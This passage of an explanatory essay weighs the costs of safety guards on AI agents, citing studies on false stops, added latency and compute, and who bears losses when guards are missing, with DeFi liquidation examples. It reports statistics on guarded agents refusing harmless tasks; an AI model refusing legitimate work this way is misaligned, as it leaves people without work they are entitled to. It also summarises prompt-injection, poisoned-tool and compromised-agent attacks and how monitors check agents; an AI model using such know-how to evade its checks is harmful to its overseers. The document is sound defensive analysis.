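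The method works because the skier can put off the decision at a small, known cost and learn something each day. *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020) cites extensions to scheduling jobs and to caching, where a computer decides which data to keep in fast memory. But an agent deciding whether to send a confidential file can't send it a little at a time. A limit of three times the best possible cost also gives little protection when a mistake costs more than the company can pay. For such actions, a designer needs a hard limit on the action itself.

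### Useful work that guarded agents refuse

Guards on AI agents have the same two drawbacks as an acceptance bound, and false stops are often the larger one. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné-Lefebvre et al., 2025) studied teams of agents in which an attacker had taken over one member. It tested general safety instructions and "vaccines", which gave agents false memories of having dealt safely with a malicious request.

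These findings suggest that securing agents may make them work together less efficiently. Even a modest refusal rate compounds when agents depend on each other. If guarded agents accept 80% of harmless requests, and a job needs three such requests accepted in a row, only about 51% of jobs succeed, assuming the refusals are independent.

CaMeL gave up only seven percentage points of task completion, but agents that control a robot or a simulated body can lose more. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), an unguarded agent completed 61.87% of safe tasks. One guard that checked the agent's plans raised false alarms on 26.76% of safe tasks, and completion fell to 45.15%. False stops alone explain nearly all of that:

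61.87% × (1 − 0.2676) = 45.3%

When the guard also received the images the agent saw, false alarms fell to 18.12% and completion rose to 50.67%, again almost exactly as calculated. But the guard also let more attacks through. A different guard, which checked the agent's perceptions instead of its plans, raised false alarms on only 2.68% of safe tasks, and completion was 59.20%.

An average rate can also hide false stops that always affect the same users. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) tested defences on prompts containing two harmless tasks. Some defences handled the first task normally but refused the second because of its position in the prompt. Such a defence would repeatedly refuse a user who habitually adds a second request at the end, even if its overall rate of false stops was low.

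### Added time and computing costs

The time a guard adds depends mostly on how often it calls a language model. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a guard for coding agents that uses a language model to judge critical system calls (requests a program makes to the operating system). The guard averaged 7.8 judgements per task. *ExpGuard* (2026) compares guards that protect an agent's stored experience from corruption. *StepGuard* (2026) tests a model trained to check each of an agent's tool calls, and *AgentRedBench* (2026) tests a small classifier that scans what the tools return.

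| How the guard decides | Added time |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules on system calls | Almost none |
| Small classifier on tool replies | 0.04 seconds per reply |
| Small classifier on stored experience | 0.7 seconds per task |
| Trained safety model on every tool call | 2.5 seconds per task |
| Language model that repairs stored experience | 9.7 seconds per task |
| Language model that audits and rewrites it | 24 seconds per task |
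| Language model on critical system calls | 48 seconds per task |
| Language model called about 64 times per task | About 210 seconds per task |

The tasks and computers differed between studies, so the table shows only rough magnitudes. The same delay matters less in a longer job. The trained safety model's 2.5 seconds made up about 7% of total task time, while the 48 seconds in the coding study lengthened a one-minute task by about 80%.

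Computing costs vary as widely. The guard in *AgentBouncer* raised the cost of a task by 38%, and the guard that called a model 64 times raised it by 364%. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) tests its own defence against poisoned tool descriptions. Harmless tasks took 0.84 million tokens without a guard, 1.22 million with that defence, and 3 to 3.5 million with each of three others.

These percentages amount to little money. The 38% increase, for example, was $0.0036 per task. If a false stop takes $5 of a person's time, it costs as much as that guard adds over about 1,400 tasks. So for most companies, a slower guard that makes fewer false stops is cheaper, unless the work is urgent.

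A guard that adds little time may be refusing legitimate work. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that some defences took less than 80% of the unguarded agent's time because they refused such work early. So it is best to measure time and cost per completed task.

Some guards do little harm to ordinary work. *LivePI* (2026) reports that a two-layer defence caused little loss on 123 everyday tasks, such as writing, email and coding. Part of its protection came from seven rules written for that set-up, including one on access to wallet credentials, and someone has to spend time writing and updating them. The classifier in *AgentRedBench* cut the attack success rate by at least 75 percentage points and flagged none of 110 harmless tool replies. That sample is too small to rule out that it wrongly flags up to 2.7% of harmless replies, which would be a nuisance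 for an agent that reads hundreds of replies a day.

### Who pays when a guard is missing

Even a guard that is worth its cost may not get built, because the company that pays for it often isn't the one that suffers without it. A company gains from a guard only if

its share of the prevented loss > cost of the guard

Suppose a guard costs $20,000 a year in delays and staff time and prevents $100,000 of expected losses. It is worthwhile overall. But if customers and strangers bear 90% of those losses, the company saves only $10,000 and does better without the guard. The company would have to bear more than 20% of the losses for the guard to save it money.

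Competition makes this worse when the fastest participant takes the whole reward. A liquidation bot that spends two seconds comparing the reported price with other markets will lose to a bot that doesn't. Bots also have no reason to check, because a falsely low price increases their profit at the borrower's expense. In the Pendle case, one liquidator handled 96% of the repayments. The check therefore belongs in the lending contract, where it slows every bot equally.

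Delays can also let people who react quickly profit at the expense of those who can't. In Amini and Feinstein's model, when an exchange quotes an out-of-date price, faster traders buy or sell at that price before it changes, and the people who supplied the exchange's tokens bear the loss.

After an error, victims often depend on the company's willingness and ability to repay them. MEXC's *Moonwell Proposes $2.68M Recovery Plan After cbETH Liquidation Incident* (2026) describes a plan to pay the 181 borrowers about $310,000 immediately, or 12% of their losses. The remaining $2.37 million would come from the protocol's future income over 12 months, so the borrowers would bear the risk that this income falls short. Binance, by contrast, compensated users within days of the October 2025 crash. Companies have a stronger reason to build the guard if they know beforehand that they will have to repay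 in full.

Reputation can also encourage companies to add guards, but those guards mostly protect the customers a company is trying to attract. Steakhouse manages money for lenders and has advertised that its vaults had no bad debt during a period of heavy liquidations. Using the lower of two prices suits lenders but gives less protection to borrowers, who lost their positions in August even though the price feed worked as intended.

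### When a light guard is enough

For small, reversible actions, a heavy guard can cost more than the errors. A guard is worth running on an action if

error rate × share caught × loss per error > running cost + false-stop rate × cost per false stop

Suppose an agent that sorts customer emails gets 1% wrong, and each mistake costs $2 to correct. A guard that catches 80% of the mistakes saves 1.6 cents per email. If it also wrongly stops 2% of emails and each stop costs $1, the false stops alone cost 2 cents per email, so it's cheaper to correct the mistakes without a guard. If the same agent issued $200 refunds that couldn't be recovered, the guard would save $1.60 per refund and easily pay for itself.

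An agent that performs both kinds of action needs both kinds of guard. The system in *Agent-Sentry* (2026) first applies two quick checks based on where the data in an action came from. It calls a language model only when those checks are inconclusive, which happened for 3.1% of actions. This added an average of 0.073 seconds per run, compared with 2.4 seconds when the model checked every action. The model doesn't review the other 96.9% of actions, so it can't catch the quick checks' mistakes on them.

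Light guards still need to limit the combined cost of repeated mistakes. One wrongly sorted email costs the shop $2, but the same mistake made 10,000 times before anyone notices costs $20,000. A daily cap, a log and a person who reviews a small random sample would catch this without slowing individual emails. An action also counts as reversible only if someone will notice the error while it can still be undone, such as within the 30 days that a wrongly deleted email stays in the recycle bin.
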